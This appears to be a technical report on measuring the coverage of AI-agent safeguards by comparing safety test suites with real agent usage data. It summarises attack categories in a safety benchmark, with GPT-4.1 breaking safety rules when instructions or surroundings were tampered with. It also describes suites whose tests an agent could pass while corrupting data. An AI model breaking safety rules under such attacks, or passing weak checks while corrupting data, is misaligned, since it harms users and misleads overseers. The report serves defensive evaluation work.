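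This is good evidence about difficulty, but it has little bearing on safeguards. The size of a code change may have nothing to do with how well a safeguard works, since a one-line command can wipe a database and a developer can usually undo 134 lines of edits. The comparison also leaves out the completeness of the task description, which the researchers used to select tasks and which is the trait most likely to help a safeguard that reads the request. Every task in both groups came with tests, so comparing the groups can't show how a safeguard handles ungradeable work.

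A more useful comparison for a safeguard would cover the number of consequential actions per task, the share of those actions that reach someone outside the company, and whether the request states what the agent may do. If the discarded tasks are gradeable, the developer can compare coverage directly. The invented company could rebuild its 60 lost gradeable tasks and run the safeguard on them. If coverage within each kind of work matched the suite's, the last two filters would only have changed the mix of work. The company would still not know the safeguard's coverage on the other 300 tasks.

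### How safety suites allocate their tasks

Suites built to test safety often fix the number of tasks per category in advance. Zheng and colleagues use 750 tasks, 50 for each combination of three services (food delivery, in-store purchases and online travel) and five places where an attacker might interfere (the user's request, the agent's environment, its memory, its tool results and its governing instructions).

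Equal numbers make the categories easy to compare, but they also give each kind of attack a fifth of the weight in any overall figure, however often it happens in real use. In the delivery tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 broke the safety rule in 14% of cases when the attacker had tampered with the surroundings and in 74% when the attacker had rewritten the governing instructions. The overall rate of 48.8% is the unweighted average of the five category rates. Since few real attackers can presumably rewrite an agent's governing instructions, the rate in real use could be much lower. The exclusion record should state the allocation rule and give results for each category so that readers can change the weights later.

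Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan specify in advance which changes to the computer are forbidden in each of their 45 *OSGuard* tasks. Twenty of the tasks test whether the agent changes the wrong thing, and 11 test whether it overwrites or deletes something it should keep. None of the 45 requires the agent to write to another person. The researchers also used only tasks that their agent could already complete in the unmodified setting, a filter that the list of tasks doesn't show. This ensures that a failure reflects unsafe behaviour rather than lack of ability, but it leaves out tasks the agent struggles with, where it may try more drastic actions.

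*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) contains 210 workplace tasks, with categories ranging from 30 tasks on financial operations to 4 on finding and analysing information. Each task specifies in advance which actions count as consequential and what evidence would show they happened. A task enters the suite only if reviewers other than its drafter confirm that the instruction is unambiguous, that the agent can do the work in a sandbox and that observable evidence supports the grading. The researchers revised drafts that fell short, but they don't report how many in their account of the review.

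For destructive operations, *Workerville* counts only actions that succeed, so a failed attempt scores as safe. This works for measuring harm, but to measure coverage, a developer would have to use the logged tool requests to separate runs in which a safeguard stopped the agent from runs in which the agent never tried.

### When nobody kept the pool

Many developers will no longer have the discarded tasks. Some may be recoverable from old drafts, annotators' spreadsheets and the suite's version history. If the suite draws on a public collection, the developer can compare the two to see which tasks were left out.

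Otherwise, the developer can apply the suite's admission rule to a new pool of tasks. Kim and colleagues tried their own rule on a third suite, DeepSWE. Only 19 of its 113 tasks had all the required information, and all 19 were requests for new features. The developer could do the same with 200 recent user requests, recording which ones the rule would reject and why. If 40% passed, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way. Today's labellers may apply the rule more strictly or more loosely than the original team did. Mixing in some tasks from the existing suite would help detect this, since all of those should pass.

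For suites like *Workerville*, whose authors wrote the tasks themselves, the largest omission may be the tasks that nobody thought of. No record can list those, and finding them requires comparing the suite with real work, as Wang and colleagues did in their survey of 43 agent benchmarks. If the number of rejected tasks is unknown, the entry should be "unknown", because a later reader might take a blank for zero.

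### Rubrics and model judges

Which tasks can be graded automatically can change. *OSWORLD 2.0* uses a language model to judge things like whether an email suits its context. The model answers a list of yes-or-no questions, and the team accepts a list only if several models answer it accurately for examples of both correct results and plausible wrong ones. These judgments make up 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score for any task. Luo and colleagues use model judges for all their grading, and the judges consult examples labelled by people.

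A rubric could make the price email automatically gradeable. If the company wrote down its current prices and the discounts each employee may grant, a model could compare the reply with them. If only the grader sees this list, the task stays the same for the agent and the safeguard. But if the developer adds the list to the request, the task becomes easier for both, and the record should list it as rewritten.

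Whether or not such judges are accurate, using them affects the labels. If "gradeable" includes whatever the latest model can judge, g will rise with each new model even though neither the suite nor its users' work has changed. It is better to reserve the label for tasks that can be checked without judgment, and to record separately which judge could grade the others, with its version and the date. Coverage figures from different years will then refer to the same division of the work.

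## Measuring what agents do in real use

An exclusion record compares a test suite with the pool of tasks it came from, but that pool may differ greatly from what users ask for. To weight coverage figures correctly, a developer needs a count of the consequential actions agents take in real use, broken down by kind of work. No public dataset provides this. The largest datasets come from companies that sell AI models and can see the traffic, and they count conversations, tool calls, tokens or downloads instead.

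### Building the Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and datasets on the work people do with Claude. For each edition, Anthropic samples traffic and uses a model to answer the same questions about every transcript, such as whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use. The model also matches each transcript to the closest task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers in each occupation do. Anthropic publishes only totals and shares, so analysts can describe the traffic without seeing anyone's conversation.

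O*NET is too long for a model to read at once, so the matching happens in stages. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, applied Anthropic's procedure to software tools for agents. The model first picks one of 12 broad groups, then one of the narrower groups inside it (400 in all), and finally one of 18,796 tasks. The model agreed with human labellers on the broad group 78% of the time, though the labellers agreed only modestly with each other (multi-rater kappa of 0.32). Stein considered the lower levels less reliable and reported only the broad groups. An Index figure for all computing work is therefore probably more trustworthy than one for a single task.

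O*NET also describes work rather than actions. The email about last year's price would count as sales or customer service whether Claude drafted a reply for the user to copy or sent the reply itself, although only sending it is a consequential action by an agent.

### Three editions in 2026

The January edition, Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026), uses traffic from November 2025. It introduced measures of the user's and the AI's skills, the complexity of the task, Claude's autonomy and success, and the purpose of the conversation. It compares Claude.ai, the chat product, with the API, where most of the use is by businesses. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of Claude.ai conversations and 46% of API records. Office and administrative tasks, such as managing email and scheduling, made up another 13% of API records. Businesses using the API mostly delegated whole tasks, while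 slightly more than half of Claude.ai conversations involved a user learning, refining the work or getting feedback.

*Learning curves* (2026), Anthropic's March edition, sampled 1 million conversations from Claude.ai and the API between 5 and 12 February. The ten most common tasks accounted for 19% of Claude.ai traffic and 33% of API traffic. By then Claude Code supplied a large share of the sampled API traffic, and it splits a piece of programming work into many small API calls, each with its own task label. An afternoon of debugging can therefore appear as dozens of records under several tasks, while a chat about a contract appears as one record.

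The June edition replaced week-long samples with continuous sampling, which matters for any estimate meant to describe a longer period. Anthropic found that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from one week in February would miss that peak. Across chat and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for work other than programming), personal use also rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

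The June edition also classifies what each conversation produced, using more than 30 types of output. Among chat and Cowork conversations, 93% produced an output of one of these types. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and technical work accounted for about a sixth. In conversations for work, documents and reports were the most common at 20%, and email drafts made up 7%.

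Few of these outputs have a single correct version that a program could check, which suggests that much real use is ungradeable. But we can't estimate g, the share of consequential actions that arise in gradeable tasks, from the output types. A report or an email draft has no lasting effect until somebody sends it, and in a chat the user usually does that. Cowork can take actions like sending itself, so it is the product most likely to contain ungradeable office actions, but the published figures combine it with chat.

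A separate score rates how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translations and calculations scored low, while apps, games and presentations scored high. Claude Code scored higher than chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 output types, and by 0.37 points on average. About a third of that difference came from a different mix of outputs. The rest came from people delegating more when producing the same type of output. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. A safeguard that depends on a user watching each step would have far fewer chances to work in Claude Code, even though the output is the same.

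The June edition of Anthropic's Index was still the latest in mid-November 2026. The Index page listed its last update as 26 June, and Anthropic's *Economics* page listed newer studies but no newer edition. One of those studies, published on 5 November, examined 207,049 sessions of scientific research. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

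Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the study of about 400,000 interactive sessions, is the most detailed source on Claude Code alone. A model assigned each session to one of nine kinds of work. Writing, fixing, testing and orchestrating code made up 56% of sessions, planning or exploring 14%, data analysis or prose 13%, and operating software, for example deploying or configuring it, 17%. Mistakes in operating software seem most likely to reach a live system, so a test suite made up of bug fixes may contain few of the product's consequential actions. A typical session had about four prompts, each followed by around 10 actions.

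Anthropic checked these labels against automatic records of the sessions. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. The study excludes non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs with nobody present to answer an approval prompt. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of nearly a million tool calls from its public API is the study closest to what a safeguard developer needs, because it counts actions instead of conversations. Claude examined each call in context, including the customer's standing instructions and the conversation so far, and judged what the agent was doing, whether a human was involved and whether any safeguard was apparent.

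Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible.

Claude also scored each call for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over clusters of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Deploying fixes to live web applications scored 3.6 and 4.8, and trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 and 7.7. The riskiest cluster in Anthropic's examples, with a risk score of 6.0, was hiding code inside apparently legitimate software to steal access keys. Anthropic gave Claude no rigid criteria for each level and regards the scores as useful for comparing actions. These scores can't be compared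 with the five-point autonomy scores in the June edition.

The low risk score for cryptocurrency trading shows why risk scores can't be used to count consequential actions. A completed trade is hard to reverse, but Claude may have scored the trades low because the sums seemed small or the trades seemed simulated. Anthropic could not determine whether any of the trades took place.

### Why 80% with a safeguard is not 80% coverage

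Agents with at least one apparent safeguard made 80% of all tool calls, but most calls are harmless, and safeguard coverage concerns only consequential ones. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, so all of these could fall within the roughly 20% made by agents with no apparent safeguard. The published percentages are therefore compatible with any coverage of irreversible calls from zero, if unprotected agents made all of them, to 100%, if they all came from agents whose safeguards worked.

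Coverage is the product of two shares:

coverage = (share of consequential actions by agents with a relevant safeguard) × (share of those on which it acts as intended)

Suppose the 80% figure were right for the share of consequential actions that face a relevant safeguard, and that the safeguards acted on 60% of those actions. Coverage would then be 48%. A safeguard is relevant only if it applies to the action in question. For example, letting an agent read files but not delete them is a safeguard, but it doesn't prevent the agent from emailing a customer.

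Human involvement has the same weakness, since a person counted as involved may have started the task without seeing the action. Involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. If irreversible actions tend to occur in long and complex tasks, fewer than 73% of them may involve a human.

A table counting the irreversible calls from agents with each kind of safeguard would help. An outsider might be able to obtain one. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude usage and Anthropic collected the aggregate data for them. The table would give an estimate of the first share, but estimating the second would still require evidence that the safeguards acted.

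### Errors in the tool-call figures

With nearly a million calls, sampling error is tiny. If the calls were independent, the margin on the 0.8% would be less than 0.02 percentage points. Errors in Claude's labels could matter far more, because irreversible calls are so rare. Suppose Claude recognises 90% of irreversible calls and wrongly flags 0.5% of reversible ones. If the true share is x, the measured share is:

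0.9x + 0.005(1 − x)

Setting this equal to 0.008 gives a true share of about 0.34%, less than half the reported 0.8%. If Claude wrongly flagged only 0.1% of reversible calls, the true share would be about 0.78%. These error rates are invented, but they show how accurate a labeller must be for a rate below 1% to be reliable. Anthropic validated its labels against internal data where possible, but privacy rules prevented it from inspecting customers' calls by hand.

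In the validation, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript may contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Its estimates of safeguards may instead be too low, because a customer's software can block an action or send it for review without leaving any trace in the API traffic.

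Anthropic could not separate test traffic from real use, which probably distorts how risky real use appears. If a large share of the irreversible calls came from tests, a developer who compared a test suite with this data, taking it to describe real work, would partly be comparing the suite with other tests.

Because Anthropic saw each call separately, the study can also miss danger that builds up over several steps. For example, a call that copies a customer list into a folder is easy to undo, and so is a later call that makes the folder public, but a stranger may download the list before anyone reverses them.

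To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic left out any cluster with too few distinct calls or too few customers. If only two customers used an agent to release payments held for house purchases, that cluster would not appear in the results, however serious its errors could be. Its calls would probably still count towards the overall 0.8%, but nobody outside Anthropic could discover that a test suite lacks them. A category's absence from the published clusters therefore isn't evidence that real users never do that kind of work.

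The study also covers a single provider over a few months. Other companies' data can show which of its findings hold elsewhere.

### Other providers, other units

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) is a study by OpenAI researchers of how people use Codex, the company's programming agent. The researchers sorted users' requests into categories with an automated classifier, calculated each user's mix of tasks, and averaged those mixes across users. Software work made up the largest share of use among individual customers, business customers and OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's staff also used Codex for research, planning, communication, recruiting and sales. At other companies, sales, marketing and recruiting staff often used it to produce documents.

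In their figures, the result depends strongly on the unit. Among business customers, the average engineer generated 26.8% of their output in Codex and the rest in ChatGPT. But Codex produced 88.3% of all engineers' combined output, because the people who used it generated so much more. For legal staff, the two figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. The 1.9% is the right figure for what a typical lawyer does, but a count of the actions a safeguard faces should give heavy users their full weight.

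Johnston and colleagues also found that 60.3% of Codex turns used an outside tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. Chat and agent datasets therefore both contain a mix of agent activity and plain conversation. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) reports a wide range of writing, communication and technical work among ChatGPT's business customers, but it classifies messages rather than actions.

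Stein's study comes from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford rather than a model provider. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Software-related tools made up 67% of the total and 90% of downloads, which Stein could count for some of the tools. Someone can download a tool that no agent ever calls. On a platform that counted uses, their share was 80%, so downloads probably overstate how much of agents' tool use is software-related.

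By February 2026, tools that change something outside the model accounted for 65% of downloads. This is consistent with Anthropic's 0.8%, because most such changes, like editing a file, are reversible. Stein also rated each tool's stakes, using a survey that asks American workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most tools that make changes supported medium-stakes occupations. But because the ratings are by occupation, they can't distinguish a routine action from a disastrous one in the same job.

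Stein compares these results with published data from other platforms, including OpenRouter (a marketplace for many companies' models) and Comet (a web browser from the search company Perplexity with a built-in agent).

| Source | What it counts | Share for software or computing |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | Queries | 30% |
| Economic Index, API, November 2025 | API records | 46% |
| Anthropic's tool-call study | Tool calls | Nearly 50% |
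| OpenRouter | Tokens | 58% |
| Stein | Published tools | 67% |
| Stein | Downloads | 90% |

The sources differ slightly in their categories and dates, but computing is a leading use in all of them. The lower figure for Comet is plausible, since people use a browser agent for shopping, travel and study as well as work.

A survey of people who build agents gives a different impression, with finance almost level with technology. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in use, and interviewed 20 teams. Among the 69 respondents who named a field, 48% mentioned technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services (some named more than one). Counting deployments gives a small finance agent as much weight as a programming agent that makes a thousand calls a day. A developer who looked only at tool calls could easily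 overlook the finance agents, some of which may handle payments.

In the survey, as in Anthropic's data, people closely supervise most agents. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports that 68% of the agents in the survey took at most 10 steps before a human had to intervene. The survey also found that 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate their agents. This is consistent with the suspicion that much deployed work is hard to grade automatically, though some of those teams may not have written a grading program.

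### What an organisation's own logs add

An organisation that runs agents can record things that no public dataset contains. Its logs can link every call to a session and a user, and separate its own tests from real work. They can also include proposed actions that a safeguard stopped, each approval prompt with the user's answer, and rare tasks that a provider would suppress from public data.

The organisation can then connect these records to what happened next. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, jellyfishresearch joined activity records from Claude Code with data from GitHub, where programmers store and review code, to study productivity. The same kind of link could show whether someone later reversed an agent's change. For office work, the equivalent evidence might be a refund, a correction sent to a customer or a complaint. An action isn't necessarily harmless if no one complains, because the customer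 may not have noticed the error.

Organisations can rarely read everything their agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. An organisation therefore has to choose which actions to label, and because consequential actions are rare, a simple random sample would waste most of the labelling effort on inconsequential ones.

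Suppose the invented company logs 500,000 tool calls in a month, of which 0.6%, or 3,000, are consequential actions. A random sample of 8,500 calls would contain only about 51 consequential actions. If 35% of those 51 came from ungradeable office work, the margin of error on that share would be about 13 percentage points.

The company can improve the estimate by having a program flag every call to a tool that can send, pay, delete, publish or change permissions. Suppose the program flags 25,000 calls, which contain 2,940 of the 3,000 consequential actions. Labelling 8,500 of the flagged calls would yield about 1,000 consequential actions and reduce the margin to about 3 points. The margin would be wider if a few users accounted for many of the actions, so the company should spread the sample across users and sessions. A model could do most of the labelling if people checked enough of its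 labels to estimate its rates of false positives and false negatives.

The company must also sample the 475,000 calls that the program didn't flag, because an agent can delete a database through a general command line without using a tool called "delete". If the company labels 2,000 of these calls and finds no consequential action, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence. That would be about 710 missed actions, nearly a fifth of the total. Labelling 20,000 unflagged calls and finding none would lower that upper limit to about 71.

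For each consequential action in the sample, the labellers would also record the kind of work and whether a program could grade the action, using the same rule as for the suite's candidate tasks. The company could then estimate the real share of each of the four kinds of work in its example.

If the logs also recorded every approval prompt, the company could measure the prompt's coverage directly by counting how many of the sampled actions had one. Measuring a classifier's coverage would take more work, because someone would first have to decide what each user had authorised. If the logs contain the tool calls but not the prompts, the company can see the mix of consequential actions in real use, but not how often the safeguard caught them.

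## Comparing test tasks with real tasks in common categories

A developer who has a list of test tasks and a sample of real actions can then sort both into the same categories and compare each category's share of the test tasks with its share of the real actions. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues sorted tasks from 43 public test suites, which contain 72,342 tasks in all. They compared the suites with the American labour market rather than with what people use agents for, but the same method works for agent use.

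### Placing test tasks in O*NET

The researchers included a suite if it tests an agent working step by step in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and if at least some of its tasks resemble real work. They built two classifications from O*NET. One sorts work by domain, into 23 job families such as legal work or business and financial operations. Each family is divided into occupations, and each occupation into tasks such as preparing adjusting journal entries. The other sorts work by skill, into 41 activities that occur in many occupations, such as getting information or working with computers.

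To save money, the researchers labelled only a sample. They drew tasks from each large suite in batches of five until new batches added almost no new categories. The sample had 10,288 tasks, with 300 each from many of the large suites. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 each task's instruction and the list of categories, and asked for every category that applied. GPT-5 assigned at least one valid domain to 91.2% of the tasks and at least one valid skill to 95.5%.

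This sampling finds categories efficiently but distorts their shares of the tasks. The researchers drew 300 of *WorkArena*'s 16,833 tasks and all 198 of *SWE-Lancer*'s. The sampling can also miss rare categories. If one task in a thousand in a large suite is legal work, a random sample of 300 will include no legal tasks about 74% of the time. The researchers reshuffled each suite's sampled tasks 500 times and found that coverage was stable, but reshuffling can't show what was in the tasks they never drew. A developer who wants to estimate each category's share should label the whole suite or a simple random sample of it.

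To check the labels, two people reviewed 90 randomly chosen tasks and marked the model's answer for each as correct, wrong, incomplete or excessive. The reviewers agreed with the model 90.9% of the time for domains and 89.3% for skills. With 90 tasks, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. The reviewers saw the model's answer before judging it, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. An appendix describes a different check, in which three graduate students judged 20 tasks from each suite. The labels matched their judgments 92% of the time for domains and 93% for skills. Most disagreements came from vague tasks, such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or programming.

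Neither check measures accuracy for a rare domain. Legal work is so scarce in these suites that a random sample of 90 tasks would more likely than not include no legal tasks.

### What taxonomy coverage counts

Together, the suites included tasks from 13 of the 23 job families in the domain classification (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 activities in the skill classification (85.4%). Skill coverage is higher because a single task in one occupation can involve several general activities.

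These figures measure taxonomy coverage, which counts a category as covered if at least one task falls in it. By this measure, a suite with a thousand programming tasks and one legal task covers both domains equally. Taxonomy coverage also has no direct connection to safeguard coverage, since a suite could include tasks from every category without containing any consequential actions.

The number of tasks per category is more informative. Management accounted for 1.4% of what Wang and colleagues call "all 19179 examples", and legal work for 0.3%. They sampled only 10,288 tasks, so the larger number probably counts task-domain pairs, which would fit their finding that 77.1% of tasks fell into more than one domain. The management figure is uncertain, because *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* reports a count of 676 from the same study, which would be 3.5% of 19,179. Even 3.5%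 is less than half of management's share of American employment.

The benchmarks focused mostly on two skills, getting information and working with computers. Working with computers alone had 6,840 tasks, while guiding and motivating subordinates had none, according to The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*. Wang and colleagues found few tasks that involve interacting with other people, which is a serious omission for testing safeguards on outgoing messages.

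### Convenience as an explanation

Wang and colleagues argue that this pattern arises because designers favour domains where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify.

Their data do rule out some alternatives. The number of test tasks doesn't follow employment or total pay, since management has very few tasks but the highest total pay of the domains they discuss. A lack of computer work can't explain why designers avoided management either, because a language model classified 88% of management work as digital, along with 70% of legal work.

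However, the researchers did not measure how easy it is to verify work in each domain, so their explanation is an inference. Other explanations are possible. People who build test suites usually know programming better than law, and public code repositories supply thousands of ready-made problems. Developers may also be testing agents on the work customers already give to agents.

A direct test would start with a random sample of real tasks from each domain. Labellers would judge which ones a program could grade, and researchers would then check whether domains with more gradeable work have more test tasks than their share of agent use would predict. Records of which tasks designers excluded could also help show whether they rejected legal tasks for lack of a checker or never tried any.

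Anthropic points out that software is comparatively easy to test and review, which makes it easier to trust an agent and catch its mistakes. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take considerable effort, which could slow adoption. If so, ease of checking influences both what people use agents for and what designers put in test suites. Test suites and real use could then cover similar subjects even if neither resembles the wider economy.

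### Employment or agent traffic

Published estimates of software's share of US employment differ. Wang and colleagues put computer and mathematical occupations at 7.6% of employment, while Anthropic's Economic Index puts them at 3.4%. The official share is also 3.4%, both in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026) and in the agency's figures for May 2024, the year of Wang and colleagues' employment data.

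The disagreement seems to come from the denominator. The Decoder reports that a chart in the study shows 5.2 million people in computing occupations. That is 3.3% of total employment, which was 155.5 million in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Dividing the study's counts for office work (18.2 million) and management (11 million) by the same total also gives shares close to the official ones. For 5.2 million to be 7.6%, the total would have to be about 68 million. The researchers may have divided by a smaller group, such as people who work mainly on computers, but they describe the result as a share of total employment. Their project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, puts 92.4% of employment outside programming. Using the official share would raise this to 96.6%, which strengthens their argument that the suites don't represent the labour market.

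The labour market is the wrong comparison for estimating how far test tasks overstate safeguard coverage, because most occupations contribute few of the actions that agents take. Employment figures are more useful for deciding which kinds of work to add to a test suite before agents commonly do that work.

Since software makes up about half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample, a suite dominated by it may resemble agent traffic quite closely. Total variation distance measures how closely. For each category, take the difference between its two shares and ignore the sign. Then add up the differences and halve the sum:

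D = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of test tasks in category i, and qᵢ is the share in the comparison group. D ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two groups have no category in common. It is also the smallest share of test tasks that would have to change category to make the two sets of shares equal. The formula halves the sum because the sum counts each misplaced task twice, once as a surplus in one category and once as a shortage in another.

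The table compares the suites in Wang and colleagues' study with American employment and with Claude API traffic from November 2025, as compiled by Stein. The figures for the suites are the study's reported counts divided by 19,179, their assumed total.

| Category | Test suites | US employment | Claude API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 45.0% | 3.4% | 51.7% |
| Office and administrative | 16.6% | 11.4% | 15.1% |
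| Everything else | 38.4% | 85.2% | 33.2% |
| Distance from the test suites | | 0.47 | 0.07 |

For the API, the differences are 6.7, 1.5 and 5.2 percentage points, which add up to 13.4. The distance is half of that, 6.7 points, or 0.07. With the slightly lower shares in Anthropic's own report (46% for computing and 13% for office work), it would be 0.04.

The close match depends partly on how the researchers counted. GPT-5 could assign several domains to a test task, whereas Anthropic matched each API record to only the closest task. If a test task counts only once per domain, the 8,622 computing labels cover 84% of the sampled tasks. Treating those tasks as computing only would raise the distance from API traffic to at least 0.32 and from employment to about 0.80. Either way, the suites look much more like agent traffic than like the labour market.

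A developer can avoid this problem by labelling test tasks and real actions in the same way. If a task belongs to two categories, it can count as half a task in each, so that every task has a total weight of one.

### From tool calls to consequential actions

A suite that matches agent traffic can still have the wrong mix of consequential actions, because some kinds of work contain far more of them than others. To convert one mix into the other, a developer multiplies each category's share of tool calls by the proportion of its calls that are consequential, then divides by the sum of these products:

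share of consequential actions = (share of calls × consequential rate) / (sum of this product over all categories)

Suppose that software accounts for 75% of the invented company's tool calls and office work for the other 25%. Suppose also that 0.4% of the software calls and 1.2% of the office calls are consequential. If the company logs 500,000 calls a month, 375,000 are software calls and 125,000 are office calls. Each group contains 1,500 consequential actions, half of the total of 3,000.

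Software makes up 80% of the company's test suite. The suite's distance is only 0.05 from tool calls but 0.30 from consequential actions. If the company compared the suite only with tool calls, it might conclude that its tests represent real use well.

If the data count conversations instead of tool calls, the developer must also multiply by the average number of calls per conversation.

Nobody outside Anthropic can do this conversion for its API sample, because Anthropic published the irreversible share of all calls, 0.8%, but not the share in each domain. If we take software as half of the calls and assume that its calls are a third as likely to be irreversible as other calls, software accounts for a quarter of the irreversible calls. If its calls are three times as likely to be irreversible, it accounts for three quarters. Both cases are consistent with the overall rate of 0.8%.

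Small labelling errors can also distort a category's share of consequential actions. Suppose the invented company's labeller catches every consequential call but wrongly flags 0.2% of the harmless ones. The measured rates of 0.4% and 1.2% would then correspond to true rates of about 0.2% and 1.0%, and software's true share would be 37.5% rather than the measured 50%. The false alarms inflate software's share because most of the harmless calls are in software. A developer should therefore check the labels separately in each category.

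### What a subject label hides

Suppose the invented company rebuilds its suite so that half of the consequential actions come from software and half from office work, as in real use. By subject, the distance falls to zero. But every test task is still gradeable, whereas half of the real actions arise in ungradeable work. Splitting each subject by gradeability reveals the difference:

| Kind of work | Real consequential actions | Rebuilt suite |
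|---|---|---|
| Gradeable software | 35% | 50% |
| Ungradeable software | 15% | 0% |
| Gradeable office work | 15% | 50% |
| Ungradeable office work | 35% | 0% |

The distance is now 0.50. Measured coverage on the rebuilt suite would be 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.85 = 90%, while true coverage is 80.75%. Matching the subjects would have reduced the inflation from 12.25 points to 9.25.

The original suite also has a distance of 0.50 across these four categories, although its inflation is larger. Distance measures how much weight is in the wrong categories, but inflation also depends on how coverage differs between those categories. If coverage within each category is the same in tests as in real use, the mix can shift the estimate by at most the distance D times the gap between the highest and lowest coverage. Here that limit is 0.50 × (0.95 − 0.65), or 15 points. Inflation would reach 15 points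 if all the misplaced weight moved from the category with the lowest coverage to the one with the highest.

Occupational labels are often a poor guide to whether a task can be graded automatically. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, recommend recording the work product a task requires separately from the part the grader checks. They examined all 25 public Integration tasks in *APEX-SWE*, a suite of software tasks. In 13 of them, an agent could alter established source data and still pass every test. In one task, the agent must write a script that uploads a list of users to cloud storage. Six tests check things like whether the script runs and whether it writes a non-empty file to the right place, but none compares the uploaded rows with the original list. The researchers wrote three scripts that altered the data, and all three passed until one check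 was added.

A program could grade the uploaded list by comparing two files. But a developer who relied on the suite's existing tests would not notice if an agent corrupted customer records and a safeguard failed to stop it. The labels should therefore distinguish work that a program could grade from work that the suite already grades.

Clarity of instructions can vary just as widely within a subject. "Delete the three test tables named in this ticket" and "tidy up the database" are both software tasks, but only the first gives a safeguard a clear limit to enforce. The agent's role matters too. Hua and colleagues note that writing a grant review as the decision-maker differs from drafting one for the decision-maker. An agent whose draft goes to a manager has less opportunity to do irreversible harm.

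Reversibility also varies within subjects. Editing a file on a programmer's own computer and deploying a fix to a live web application are both software engineering, but only the deployment affects customers. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually support the less dangerous parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. A suite of image-processing tasks would therefore count as covering healthcare without testing how a safeguard handles a prescription.

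Test tasks may also be simpler than the work they resemble. Wang and colleagues measured complexity by the number of steps in an agent's workflow and found that most tasks outside computing, business and office work had six steps or fewer. They also found that 27% of test tasks required only one skill. If a safeguard becomes less reliable in longer sessions, short test tasks would overstate its coverage even if they were on the right subject.

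For safeguards, it often makes more sense to classify tasks by activity than by occupation. *Working with AI* (2025) labels each conversation with all the O*NET work activities that apply, because those activities occur across occupations. The email about last year's price would then fall under communicating with people outside the organisation, along with a lawyer's letter and a clinic's message to a patient, and the same approval rule may apply to all three.

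A developer could record subject, gradeability, clarity and reversibility for every task. Splitting each of these into two levels gives 16 categories, so the invented company's 240 tasks would average 15 per category. Finer categories can increase the measured distance but never reduce it, and some of the increase will be due to chance. Two random samples of 100 actions from the same population would differ by about 0.06 on average with two equally common categories, and by about 0.22 with 16. To estimate the distance due to chance alone, the developer can pool the test tasks and the real actions, split them at random into groups of the original sizes, and recalculate the distance many times.

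### Finding categories with no test tasks

The categories have to come from a general classification, records of real use, or both, because categories drawn from the test suite itself cannot show what the suite is missing. The developer then counts the test tasks and the real consequential actions in each category.

The invented company could do this with the roughly 1,000 consequential actions that it labelled from its logs:

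| Consequential action | Test tasks | Real actions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or overwriting data | 120 | 210 |
| Changing access permissions | 72 | 140 |
| Releasing a new version to customers | 0 | 150 |
| Paying a fixed invoice | 48 | 150 |
| Replying to a customer | 0 | 230 |
| Agreeing terms with a supplier | 0 | 119 |
| Sending a legal notice | 0 | 1 |

The suite has tasks in three of the seven categories, so its taxonomy coverage is 43%. The other four categories contain half of the real actions, with customer replies accounting for 23% of the total. Adding a test task about legal notices would raise taxonomy coverage to 57%, but legal notices make up only 0.1% of real actions. The company would do better to start with customer replies, unless a bad legal notice could cause far more damage than a bad reply.

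A category with no test tasks and no real actions, such as operating a crane, needs no attention unless the product changes. If a category has real actions but no test tasks, reweighting the results from other categories won't fill the gap.

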